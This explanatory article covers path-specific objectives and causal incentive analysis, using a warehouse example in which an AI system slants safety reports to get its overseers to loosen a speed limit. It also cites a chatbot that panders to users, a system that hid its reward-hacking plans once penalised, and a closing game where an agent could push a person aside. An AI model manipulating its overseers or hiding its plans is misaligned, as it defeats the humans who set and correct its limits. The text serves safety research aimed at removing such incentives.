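# Path-specific objectives that ignore effects flowing through human overseers

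## How an AI can gain by changing the people who set its limits

A path-specific objective scores an AI system's actions by counting some of their consequences and ignoring others, depending on the causal route by which they come about. Researchers in AI safety have proposed such objectives for systems that work under human oversight. The overseers are the people who write, approve, revise or enforce a system's limits, such as a regulator or a company's safety team. Because overseers can change the limits, a system that scores better under looser ones may raise its score by influencing the overseers instead of working on its task. The proposal is based on causal modelling, mostly as developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and on newer research into the incentives of artificial agents.

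### A warehouse and its safety board

Suppose an AI system runs a fleet of warehouse robots, and a safety board sets the fleet's speed limit. The fleet moves 10 units of goods under a strict limit and 16 under a loose one. Before the board reviews the limit, the system sends it a report. If the report is plain, the board loosens the limit with probability 0.1. The system can instead send a slanted report that emphasizes the cost of delays and mentions near misses only briefly. Preparing the slanted report reduces output by 1 unit, but the board then loosens the limit with probability 0.6.

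Call the system's action A (which report it sends), the state of the board H (what its members believe, and the limit they set), and the score U (goods moved, less any cost of the report). The designers have told the system to maximise the expected value of U. Its two options come out as follows:

- plain report: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 16 = 10.6
- slanted report: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 16 − 1 = 12.6

So the system slants the report. This does not require ill will towards the board. A loose limit is worth 6 units, and slanting the report raises the probability of getting one by 0.5, for an expected gain of 3 units. Slanting uses up 1 unit, so the system comes out 2 ahead. The fleet never exceeds the limit in force, so an inspector who checked only the robots' speeds would find nothing wrong.

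Milder versions of this already occur. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, notes that a chatbot trained to say what users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. In this case, the user's approval is the limit, and the chatbot influences it through flattery.

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that giving the system a kinder goal would not solve the problem. A goal that adds up the welfare of a whole population rules out destroying that population, but it hardly protects the few people who can overrule the system. If seven people in a population of 10,000 had that power, and the system ruined all their lives by capturing them, total welfare would fall by about 0.07 per cent. On Clark's accounting, the capture is worthwhile as soon as it recovers more than that share of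 the goal. The argument assumes that welfare adds up in this simple way and that the harm stays with the seven. Its most doubtful assumption is that the agent treats its goal as settled and expects nothing useful from being overruled. An agent that expected the seven to catch its mistakes would value keeping them well informed, however large the population. Clark grants that researchers disagree about how many real systems treat their goals as settled.

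### Why a better reward is hard to write

The obvious fix is to penalize slanted reports, but the designers must then specify which reports are slanted. In the example, any penalty above 2 units makes the plain report the better choice, and that would be enough if only two reports were possible. A real system chooses among an enormous number of reports, because it can pick which true incidents to mention, in what order, and on which day to send the file. To identify the slanted ones, the designers must know what the board *ought* to believe after reading, including how dangerous the fleet is at the higher speed and how many late deliveries an injury outweighs. If they could specify all of that, they would have little need for a board.

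Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world *delicate* when a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily harm it. They list several reasons a reward can be hard to specify, and most apply to the warehouse. There may be no defensible ranking of the beliefs a board could hold, or there may be one that nobody trusts the designers to describe. Sometimes the designers could write the reward but not enforce it, for example if the board imposed the fines and the system had already won the board over. Sometimes roles need to stay separate. A judge may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the politics, and a warehouse system should not hold a view on the right speed limit.

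Putting the board's state into the reward also gives the system a new reason to influence the board. Suppose the designers subtract 7 units from the system's reward whenever the board loosens the limit. A loose limit is now worth 9 and a strict one 10, so the system gains by keeping the board strict, if necessary by hiding a good safety record.

Song and colleagues cite an AI system that exploited flaws in the scoring of its programming work. When the developer trained it not to plan such exploits, it kept planning them but learned to hide the plans. This is one case, and it involved code rather than overseers, but it shows how penalizing visible slanting could make the slanting harder to see.

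The AI in the example has reason to influence the board's beliefs even though its reward, U, counts only goods and the cost of a report. The board's beliefs determine the limit, which determines the speed of the robots and therefore how many goods they move. Farquhar and colleagues make the general point that an agent still has reason to influence the delicate part of the world when its reward never mentions that part, so long as the part affects something the reward does mention.

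### The causal model of the warehouse

To identify exactly where the gain from slanting comes from, we need a model we can use to answer "what if" questions, such as a structural causal model. In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random noise term. The noise terms represent whatever the model leaves out and are independent of one another. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of incentives on such models.

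In the warehouse the board's noise term can be a number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, which stands for how open the board happens to be to a higher speed on the day. The function for H then works like this:

| Noise term | Limit after a plain report | Limit after a slanted report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | loose | loose |
| 2 to 6 | strict | loose |
| 7 to 10 | strict | strict |

These rows reproduce the probabilities 0.1 and 0.6, and they also specify what the same board would have done with the other report. If the noise term is 4 and the board has just loosened the limit after a slanted report, then in this model it would have stayed strict after a plain one. Other functions fit the same two probabilities but give different answers, for example one in which the board's reactions to the two reports are independent. Data on how often boards loosen their limits cannot show which function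 is correct, so whoever builds the model has to choose one.

The do-operation represents an intervention from outside. For example, do(H = strict) replaces the board's function with the constant "strict", as if a national regulator had fixed the limit regardless of the report. U is then 10 after a plain report and 9 after a slanted one. Under do(H = loose), the figures are 16 and 15. With the board held fixed in either state, slanting lowers U by 1, so the AI can gain from slanting only by changing the board's decision. Observing that the limit is loose gives an auditor some evidence that the report was slanted, but setting it loose gives a regulator none, because the intervention cuts the link between the report and the limit.

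A causal influence diagram depicts such a model when an agent chooses one of the variables. It has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and it marks some nodes as decisions and others as utilities. A decision node has no function until the agent adopts a policy, which becomes its function. The warehouse diagram has three nodes and three arrows: A → H, because the board reads the report; H → U, because the limit governs output; and A → U, because slanting the report directly subtracts a unit from U. If the system could look up last year's limit before writing the report, that limit would be a fourth node with an arrow into A.

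### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues (2021) use these tools to define when an agent has a use for controlling a variable. H(a) is the state the board would reach if the action were a, and U(A, H(a)) is the score when the agent takes action A but the board is in that state. There is an instrumental control incentive on H if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U(A, H(a)) differs from the expected value of U. In words, the agent would score differently if the board responded to some action other than the one the agent chose.

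Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, suggest picturing an agent with two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through the board and one that acts in every other way. The agent has an incentive to influence the board if changing the first copy changes the score. In the warehouse, the optimal action is the slanted report, with an expected score of 12.6. If the second copy stays "slanted", so that the system still loses 1 unit, but the first is set to "plain", so that the board responds as it would to a plain report, the expected score falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 16 − 1 = 9.6. The incentive therefore exists, and influence over the board is worth 3 units.

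A system can have an incentive in this sense without acting on it. Suppose producing the slanted report lowers the score by 4 units instead of 1. The expected score is then 9.6 for the slanted report and 10.6 for the plain one, so the system sends the plain report. The incentive remains, because the expected score would be 13.6 if the board responded to the plain report as it does to the slanted one. The system behaves well only because the deduction for slanting is large, and it would stop if it got better at producing slanted reports and the deduction shrank enough.

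The diagram can also be used to check whether an incentive is possible, without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues (2021) proved that a diagram with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility node through that variable. Here the path is A → H → U. "Admits" means that some choice of functions produces the incentive, but the actual functions may not. If the board never read its reports, or if the loading bay could handle only 10 units at any speed, the incentive would be zero even though the diagram could have the same arrows.

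The test also excludes things that would help the agent but that it cannot influence. More customer orders might raise the fleet's output, but no arrow leads from the report to the orders, so there is no instrumental control incentive on them. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, used a broader notion, the "intervention incentive", which would have included the orders. One application in that paper is close to the warehouse example. A question-answering system earns its reward when its answers turn out to be correct, and people read the answers and act on them. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction true. The path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, and the answer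 affects the world through its readers. The 2021 paper has a recommender system that can earn more clicks by shifting its users' opinions. It applies the same analysis to the worry, which it credits to Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI would manipulate its overseer to obtain reward.

Everitt and colleagues (2021) list several limits of the graphical test. It doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, it requires someone to know the causal structure beforehand, and it copes badly with causal relations that change over time. The last limit matters here because a board that has been misled before will start to discount what it reads, and the 0.6 will drift down. According to Everitt, Fox and colleagues, the single-decision test is safe to use when nothing else adapts to the change under study. Human overseers are unlikely to meet that condition. Finding an incentive in the analysis also doesn't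 guarantee that a trained system will respond to it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats this kind of analysis as descriptive and points out that an incentive which never enters an agent's decision problem will not change its behaviour. The warehouse calculation holds for a system that actually maximises U and has a roughly correct picture of the board.

### Overseers inside the world model

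The same gap can appear in a much stricter approach to AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a formal proof or an upper bound on the probability of harm. The guarantee comes from a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions lead to outcomes; a safety specification, which states what outcomes are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. If the warehouse's specification is "no robot exceeds the limit in force", a verifier could prove that a system meets it even if the system slants every report it sends. The paper requires the world model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification. A revision of the specification is surely one of these, so the model should include the people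 who can revise it and whatever the system tells them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that world models will often have to include human behaviour. They doubt that such a model can be both accurate and open to inspection, so they suggest that it allow each person a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. Including the board in the model would show how the system's reports can change the limit, but the system would still gain by changing it that way.

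To fix this, Farquhar and colleagues propose scoring each action as if the overseers were in the state they would have reached under a default action, ā, such as sending the plain report. The system's influence on the board then adds nothing to its score, because the objective counts only the path-specific effect of the action, which is the part that reaches U without passing through H.

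## Measuring an effect along some causal paths and not others

Epidemiologists wanted to measure such effects well before anyone thought of using them to score AI systems. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives the example of asking how much of the change in people's heart attack risk when they stop smoking does not come through their blood pressure. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland proposed a formula for that part in 1992 and called it the "pure direct effect". Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, adopted their definition, renamed it the "natural direct effect" and extended it to any chosen set of causal paths.

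### Total, direct and indirect effects

Each of these effects compares an action a with a default action ā. In the warehouse, a is the slanted report and ā is the plain one. The *total effect* is the change in the expected score when the system switches from ā to a and everything downstream responds:

E[U(a, H(a))] − E[U(ā, H(ā))] = 12.6 − 10.6 = +2

An ordinary randomized experiment can measure this, for example by sending slanted reports to some boards and plain ones to others.

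An experimenter can measure the part of the effect that bypasses the board by fixing the limit at a chosen value and switching the report. The resulting change is the *controlled direct effect*. In the warehouse, it is −1 at either limit.

The *natural direct effect* instead leaves each board in the state it would have reached by itself under the default:

E[U(a, H(ā))] − E[U(ā, H(ā))] = 9.6 − 10.6 = −1

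The expression U(a, H(ā)) is a *nested counterfactual*, because it has one "what if" inside another. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same kind of expression.

The natural and controlled effects are equal in the warehouse, but they can differ. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. If a doctor gives the patient aspirin whether or not they take the drug, the drug helps, so there is a controlled direct effect. But the natural direct effect is zero, because the patient would take no aspirin if they weren't on the drug, and the drug does nothing without it.

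The *natural indirect effect* keeps the action at its default and changes only the board's reaction:

E[U(ā, H(a))] − E[U(ā, H(ā))] = 13.6 − 10.6 = +3

The indirect effect has no controlled version, because fixing the limit at any value blocks the path through the board and leaves the direct path from the report to the score open.

All of these figures are differences between cells of one small table of expected scores:

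| Report, for every purpose except the board's reaction | Board reacts to a plain report | Board reacts to a slanted report |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| Slanted | 9.6 | 12.6 |

The natural direct effect runs down the left-hand column, the natural indirect effect runs along the top row, and the total effect runs from the top left to the bottom right.

### When the parts add up

Here −1 and +3 add up to the total of +2 because slanting lowers the score by 1 unit in both columns of the table, whatever the limit is.

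Suppose instead that slanting loses the system 1 unit under a strict limit and 3 under a loose one, because faster robots attract more inspectors and the system has to keep up its story for each of them. The bottom row of the table becomes 9.4 and 11.4. The total effect is +0.8, the natural direct effect is −1.2 and the natural indirect effect is still +3. The direct and indirect effects add up to +1.8, which is 1 unit more than the total effect.

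Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse switch. Here, the reverse switch keeps the report slanted but goes back from the slanted report's board to the plain report's board, which changes the score by 9.4 − 11.4 = −2. The natural direct effect is −1.2, so the total effect is −1.2 − (−2) = +0.8. The same total splits into −1.2 and +2 if the report changes first, or −2.2 and +3 if the board changes first. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, note that the two splits agree when the treatment and the intermediate variable do not interact, and generally differ when they do. With an interaction, "the part of the gain that came through the board" therefore has no single value, and anyone who reports a value has to say what they held fixed.

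### Any set of paths

Many diagrams have more than one intermediate variable, and the paths worth excluding may share arrows with paths worth keeping. Pearl's general definition covers these cases. Each arrow is either kept or excluded, and every variable is recomputed with its usual function and noise term. A variable receives the new value of its cause along a kept arrow, and the value the cause would have had under the default action along an excluded one. The *path-specific effect* is the resulting score minus the score under the default.

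In the three-node warehouse diagram, excluding the arrow A → H gives U(a, H(ā)) again, so the natural direct effect is the simplest case.

Excluding a path is different from fixing a variable. Pearl's example is a drug company that wants to know how well its drug would work if it no longer caused headaches. Setting every patient's headaches to zero would give the wrong answer, because it would also remove headaches that the drug didn't cause. Similarly, excluding the report's influence on the board still allows the board to loosen the limit for other reasons. Another of Pearl's examples, similar to the warehouse, is a firm that wants to know what a decision would be worth if its competitor did not react to it.

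### The site manager

A path-specific effect may be well defined but impossible to measure from the available data. A quantity is *identifiable* from a kind of data if the data and the causal diagram together allow only one value for it. If two models fit the same diagram and the same data but give different values, the quantity is not identifiable, and collecting more data of that kind will not help.

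Suppose the warehouse has a site manager, M, who reads the report, advises the board and runs the floor. The board does not read the report and follows the manager's advice. After reading the report, the manager is either confident or cautious. The probability of being confident is 0.1 after a plain report and 0.6 after a slanted one. The manager recommends a loose limit if confident and a strict limit if cautious. A cautious manager also keeps the robots slow whatever the limit, so the fleet moves 16 units only if the limit is loose and the manager is confident, and otherwise moves 10. The expected scores are still 10.6 and 12.6.

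The designers want to exclude the path through the board, A → M → H → U, but keep the path A → M → U, because helping the manager run the floor is part of the system's job. They therefore need the score when the manager runs the floor after a slanted report and advises the board after a plain one. Since 6 extra units arrive only if both versions of the manager are confident, the expected score is

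9 + 6 × P(the manager would be confident after either report)

No experiment gives that probability. One manager might be easily won over, so that a slanted report would convince them whenever a plain one would. The probability is then 0.1, and the path-specific effect is 9.6 − 10.6 = −1. Another might trust plain figures and distrust a sales pitch, so that a slanted report would fail whenever a plain one would work. The probability is then 0, and the effect is −1.6. Both managers are confident 10 per cent of the time after plain reports and 60 per cent after slanted ones, and every experiment on the report, the manager or the board has the same results for both. The plain report is preferred under both models, but a system with thousands of reports to choose from could rank them differently under each.

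Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved exactly when this problem arises. In a model with independent noise terms, the effect of A on U along the kept paths cannot be identified, even from every possible experiment, if and only if there is a variable R, other than A, such that:

- a kept path leads from A to R,
- a kept path leads from R to U, and
- an excluded path also leads from R to U.

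They call R a *recanting witness*, since it would have to behave as if A had one value along one path and another value along the other. The site manager is one. Farquhar and colleagues mistakenly add a "no" when they restate the theorem, so the effect appears unidentifiable when there is no such variable. They apply the theorem correctly in their own example.

Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS. In their model, it can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. A researcher might ask how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT. Experiments cannot answer this, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. Experiments can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.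 Likewise, a site manager who advised the board but had nothing to do with the floor would cause no difficulty.

Recanting witnesses are probably common wherever people supervise a system by looking at its results. A backlog of orders slows later deliveries, and the board also hears about it, so the backlog becomes a recanting witness if designers exclude only its influence on the board. This is why Farquhar and colleagues say that the effects they need are not identifiable from experiments once the system acts over more than one time step.

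Designers can avoid the problem by excluding more paths. Avin and colleagues showed that every identifiable path-specific effect is equivalent to one in which all the excluded arrows start at the action. In the warehouse, that means cutting A → M, so the manager does both jobs as if the report had been plain. The effect is then −1 for both kinds of manager, but the system gets no credit for a report that helps the manager run the floor. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) analyses a similar diagram with an extra arrow, which here would mean the board also reads the report directly. In that diagram, under the standard assumptions, data can identify the total contribution of the two paths through the manager but not each path's share.

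In linear models the effect is identifiable even with a witness, because only averages matter there. Hidden common causes make the conditions stricter, and *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) credits Ilya Shpitser with the version of the criterion that covers them.

### An assumption across two worlds

The theorem assumes that the noise terms of different variables are independent. Statisticians have argued about this assumption for decades.

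In the original diagram, without a manager, analysts usually assume *cross-world independence* to calculate the natural direct effect from data, which means that the score the system would get with action a and a fixed limit h is statistically independent of the limit the board would have chosen under ā. This assumption lets them average the scores for each limit among the cases with a slanted report and weight each average by how often boards choose that limit after a plain report.

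In the warehouse the assumption holds trivially, since output depends only on the report and the limit. Suppose instead that the score records only whether the fleet meets its monthly target, which depends partly on luck. After a plain report, the fleet meets the target with probability 0.6 under a strict limit and 0.9 under a loose one. After a slanted report, these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8. With the board acting as it would have after a plain report, the probability of meeting the target is calculated as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53 for a slanted report, against 0.63 for a plain one, so the natural direct effect is −0.10. But multiplying 0.1 by 0.8 assumes that whether the board would loosen the limit after a plain report is independent of whether the fleet would meet the target after a slanted report under a loose limit. In the months when the board would have loosened the limit after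 a plain report, a fleet with a slanted report could do much better or much worse than usual.

Checking this would require observing the same month twice, once with each report. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe a trial that would do this by observing someone under one condition, putting everything back as it was, and observing the same person under the other. This is rarely possible in medicine, and it is impossible here because the board would still know what the first report said.

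They also show how the assumption can fail without any of the usual warning signs. In their example, researchers want to know how much knee replacement improves quality of life other than by helping people walk faster. A hypothetical gene slows the walking of people with their own knees and causes scarring in people who have surgery. It doesn't affect walking after surgery, because the joint is artificial, and people who don't have surgery have no surgical scars. Within either group, then, the gene causes no confounding. But it links a person's walking speed *without* surgery to the same person's quality of life *with* surgery, and the calculation requires those two to be independent. Earlier studies had found genetic components in both walking speed and scarring.

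Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, generalized the objection by comparing several kinds of causal model that can share the same diagram. Pearl's model has independent noise terms, which imply cross-world independence. A more cautious model, which Robins introduced in 1986, assumes independence only among outcomes that could occur together under one intervention, which experiments could in principle check. The natural direct effect is identifiable under Pearl's model but not under Robins's. Two people can therefore agree on every arrow and every experimental result and still disagree about whether the data determine the effect.

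Robins, Richardson and Pearl (2010) exchanged letters about these issues in *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, a blog on Pearl's work. Robins and Richardson argued there that causal claims have to be tied to possible manipulations, since otherwise it is unclear which counterfactual world is meant. Pearl held in 2001 that people can judge independence between counterfactuals only by thinking about the mechanisms that produce them, which a structural model describes. That is a reasonable way to arrive at an assumption, but it doesn't resolve the complaint that nobody can test the assumption afterwards.

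### Ways around the assumption

One response is to drop the assumption and accept a range of possible values for the effect. Robins and Richardson derived bounds for the case where every variable takes only two values. In the monthly-target example, the natural direct effect must lie between −0.23 and −0.03, so slanting directly lowers the chance of meeting the target, whatever the relation between the two worlds. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, showed that no value outside Robins and Richardson's bounds is possible but that the true range can be narrower. The bounds are often less helpful than in this example, and Andrews and Didelez remark that researchers tend to regard them as uninformative when they are wide and include zero.

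Robins and Richardson replaced the nested counterfactual with a question that an ordinary experiment could answer. Their approach applies when an action has two components that someone could vary separately, each with its own route to the outcome. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018), in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, use smoking as an example. Smoking exposes people to both smoke and nicotine, while a nicotine patch delivers only the nicotine. In the warehouse, the components are the work of preparing a report and the text that reaches the board. In one arm of a trial, the system could prepare a slanted report, at a cost of 1 unit, while a clerk delivers a plain one. The expected score in that arm would be 9.6, the same as the nested counterfactual. Breum and colleagues note that a trial with four arms, one for each combination of the two components, could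 in principle check the assumptions behind this approach.

So experiments can measure some of these quantities, contrary to the common remark that none can. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes experiments of this type, which send a changed value to some of a variable's effects and the original value to the others. The recanting witness again limits what they can measure. A clerk can give the board a different report from the one the system wrote, but cannot give the same manager one report to use on the floor and another to use when advising the board. Researchers who split the action into components must decide which component reaches the manager, and Breum and colleagues show that the definition of the effect depends on that decision.

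Other researchers replace the intermediate variable with a random draw. The score then uses a limit drawn from the distribution of limits that boards set after plain reports, instead of the limit this particular board would have set. For the site manager, this makes the expected score 9 + 6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 9.36, an effect of −1.24, and experiments can supply every number in the calculation. The "recanting twin" in the title mentioned above applies roughly the same method to the witness, by giving one of the two jobs to a second manager with the same general tendencies. Nabi and Benkeser object that such an effect answers a different question, since it need not describe how the treatment works in anyone, and that doctors would rarely assign a patient's condition at random. The second objection matters less for an AI system's designers, who can make the draw inside the scoring program without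 doing anything to a real board.

Nabi and Benkeser suggest looking for a sign, present before the action, of what the intermediate variable would have been under the default. In the warehouse, this could be a poll of the board before the report arrives. The poll would have to distinguish boards that would stay strict after a plain report from boards that would be loose after either report. The noise table in the previous section meets these conditions because a slanted report there can loosen a limit but never tighten one. A board that tightened its limit in response to a slanted report would violate them. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings, but if the sign can be observed, data can at least show that some of them are false.

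Farquhar and colleagues rely mainly on simulation. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a fully specified structural causal model determines the answer to any counterfactual question. In the site manager example, the program draws a noise term and runs the manager's function twice with it, once for each report. It gives the board the manager's reaction to the plain report, gives the floor the reaction to the slanted report, and computes U. It repeats this for many draws and averages the results. The recanting witness is not a problem here, because a simulated manager can read both reports.

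The simulation gives a definite number, but the programmer has to choose part of the model, as with the board's noise table. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) calls this counterfactual part arbitrary and unfalsifiable, unlike the part that experiments can usually test. A simulator of the easily convinced manager returns −1, and one of the suspicious manager returns −1.6. This may be tolerable for a designer, who needs a scoring rule that doesn't reward influence over the board, whereas an epidemiologist wants to know what really happens in patients. Both simulators provide such a rule, but the designer cannot claim to have measured how much of the system's effect on the real warehouse bypassed the real board.

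### Choosing treatments by a path-specific effect

The work described so far measures the effect of an action that someone has already chosen. Choosing actions to *maximise* a path-specific effect is a further step, which researchers first took in medicine. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) shows when this is possible and tests the method on simulated data. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser then applied it to the records of more than 50,000 HIV patients in Nigeria, who had joined a treatment programme that Harvard ran under PEPFAR, the US government's AIDS relief plan.

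An HIV drug affects a patient's health chemically, and also through how reliably the patient takes it, because toxic drugs are hard to keep taking. Nabi and colleagues looked for the treatment rule with the best chemical effect, with toxicity and adherence held at the levels a reference treatment would have produced. The rule covered two decisions, one at the start and one after six months. Farquhar and colleagues overlook the second decision when they describe the work as covering a single time step. The outcome was the logarithm of the patient's CD4 count, a measure of the immune system, after a year.

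This effect is identifiable even though it spans two decisions, because every excluded arrow starts at a treatment decision. That restriction also means some influence on adherence still counts. For example, the method includes the effect of the first drug raising a patient's CD4 count if the improvement changes how faithfully the patient takes the next drug. A warehouse objective built the same way would ignore the report's effect on the board but still count the effect of the fleet's results on the board.

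The table shows the estimated average outcome under the best rule of each kind, with 95 per cent intervals. The average in the records was 5.64 for the two-decision problem and 5.54 for a simpler version with one decision and a six-month outcome.

| Estimation method | Decisions | Best rule for the chemical effect | Best rule for the overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-formula | 2 | 6.89 (5.76 to 7.10) | 6.79 (5.68 to 6.90) |
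| Q-learning | 2 | 7.34 (6.10 to 7.55) | 6.89 (5.82 to 7.12) |
| Value search | 1 | 5.58 (5.54 to 5.62) | 5.56 (5.55 to 5.58) |
| G-estimation | 1 | 5.62 (5.50 to 5.67) | 5.79 (5.59 to 6.04) |

Nabi and colleagues suggest that the path-specific rules do better in the two-decision problem because the chemically stronger drugs are sometimes harder to take. The evidence for any difference is weak, because the intervals overlap in every row and the difference is reversed in the last. The largest figure, 7.34, is also hard to believe. If the logarithms are natural, it corresponds to a typical count of about 1,540, slightly above the normal range of 500 to 1,500, whereas the typical patient in the records had about 280. The study shows that researchers can do this kind of optimisation on real data, but not that patients would benefit.

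The two columns also describe different situations. The figures for the chemical effect are forecasts for patients whose toxicity and adherence stay at the reference level. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* addresses clinics that can keep them there, perhaps by supervising how patients take their pills. In a clinic that can't, the same rule might assign a strong drug to patients who will soon stop taking it. The warehouse is like the clinic that can't. Nobody keeps the real board in the state that a plain report would have produced, so a system that maximises the path-specific effect chooses its actions for a board that may differ from the one that reads its report.

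## The path-specific objective, step by step

Farquhar and colleagues build this mismatch in on purpose. A clinic wants a rule that works for its actual patients, but designers who worry about a captured safety board want a score that ignores the system's effects on the real board, so that the system has nothing to gain by influencing it.

### Dividing the world in two

Their construction starts from a Markov decision process, a model that runs in steps, where each new state depends only on the previous state and the action. They split the state into two parts, the delicate state H and everything else, S. In the warehouse, H is the board's beliefs and the limit it sets, while S includes the robots, the goods and the hours spent on reports. Each part can influence the other at the next step, and the reward can depend on both.

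The delicate state can be the machinery that computes the reward, as well as a group of people, since a system that alters this machinery may escape the penalty for doing so. It can also be a market price. The reasons for not writing a reward in the warehouse case apply here too, and Farquhar and colleagues add a legal one: rewarding a trading system for moving a price could amount to market manipulation.

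The designers decide which variables go into H, and the method protects only those. If they leave the site manager in S, the system still gains by winning the manager over so that the floor runs faster, though it gains nothing from what the manager then tells the board. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice a complicated ethical decision and admit that it is often unclear how to divide a real setting into variables. They also require H to be robust to side effects, since the method does not prevent unintended influence.

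### The definition

A path-specific objective for a single decision depends on three choices: which arrows of the causal diagram to keep, a default action ā, and a policy π that supplies the system's later actions. The score of an action a is its path-specific effect on the total reward U along the kept arrows, compared with ā.

To protect the overseers, Farquhar and colleagues cut every arrow that runs into H from the system's actions or from S, at this step and all later ones. Cutting only the arrows from the actions would leave an indirect path through S. The system could sway the board by arranging a spotless week on the warehouse floor just before a review. The HIV treatment rule left indirect paths of this kind open. The board can still change its mind over time in the model, and its limit still applies to the robots.

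Their Proposition 1 states what the objective becomes after these cuts. With H standing for the board's whole sequence of states, the score for any one set of noise terms is

U(a, H(ā)) − U(ā, H(ā))

No kept path leads from the action to H, so H takes the values it would have had under the default action ā. Everything else responds to the action a as usual. The second term is the same for every candidate action, so the designers can drop it and rank actions by U(a, H(ā)).

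### The same thing as a procedure

A program that has a causal model of the warehouse can compute the scores as follows:

1. Fix the default action, here the plain report.
2. Draw a value for every noise term in the model.
3. Run the model with the default action and record the board's state at every step. This record is the counterfactual overseer state.
4. Run the model again for each candidate action, with the same noise terms. Wherever a function needs the board's state, supply the recorded one. Compute everything else afresh and add up the rewards.
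5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for many draws and average the totals for each candidate.
6. Carry out the candidate with the highest average.

In step 6 the system acts in the real world, where the real board reads the report and reacts to it. At the next decision, the procedure starts again from the real board's current state.

With the ten noise values from the warehouse model, the calculation is short enough to show in full:

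| Board's noise term | Recorded limit | Plain report | Slanted report, ordinary score | Slanted report, path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | loose | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 to 6 | strict | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| 7 to 10 | strict | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Average | | 10.6 | 12.6 | 9.6 |

The two scores for the slanted report differ only in the second row, where slanting wins over a board that would have stayed strict after a plain report. This happens for five of the ten noise values and adds 6 units each time, for an average of 3 units, which is the entire gain from influencing the board.

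The record must not depend on the candidate action, even indirectly. If step 3 used a survey of the board taken after the real report had gone out, the system could raise its score by choosing a report that changes the survey results. The accuracy of the estimate matters less for the incentive. If the model wrongly predicts that half of all boards will loosen the limit after a plain report, the scores become 13 and 12, and the system still sends the plain report. Farquhar and colleagues note that even their rougher ways of estimating the default state remove the incentive. But a bad estimate makes the system's work worse, because it plans around a limit it may not have.

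### Judging one decision at a time

The total reward from today's report depends on what the system does next month, but a decision node has no function until a policy supplies one. The theorem linking incentives to paths also covers only a single decision. Farquhar and colleagues therefore set the later decisions using the policy the system currently expects to follow. Each later decision then behaves like any other variable, leaving today's action as the only free choice. Next month, that month's action becomes the free choice and gets its own default run.

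Winning over the board today does not raise the system's score today, even though the system can predict that it would later start its calculations from a looser limit and run the fleet faster. Today's simulation uses the default board all the way to the end, and the simulated later actions respond to that board too.

One awkward feature of the formal definition is that the default run differs from the candidate's run only in today's action, and both follow π afterwards. If π would slant next month's report, the board in the default run will also read a slanted report. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues prefer a default run that follows a trustworthy policy throughout.

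### Why the incentive disappears

The test for an instrumental control incentive keeps the system's best action for every other purpose, lets the overseers respond to a different action, and checks whether the expected score changes. Under the ordinary score it fell from 12.6 to 9.6. Under the path-specific score it cannot change, for these reasons:

1. For any given noise terms, the default run gives the overseers' state a single value, H(ā).
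2. The best action, a*, therefore scores U(a*, H(ā)).
3. Now let the overseers respond to some other action, a′. In the model that produces the score, H has no input from the system's action, either directly or through S, so it is still H(ā).
4. The score is still U(a*, H(ā)).
5. This holds for all values of the noise terms, so the two expected scores are equal.

Everitt and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove one half of their theorem, that there is no incentive without a path.

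The proof applies to the model used to compute the score, but in the real warehouse the board still reacts to whatever it reads in the report. The proof also assumes that the system is optimal for the path-specific objective, which a trained system may not be.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with a small game. An agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gets the agent there late, for a reward of 1. The short path would get it there in time, for a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can also barge the person into the river, which earns no reward itself but clears the short path. The person's position is the delicate state.

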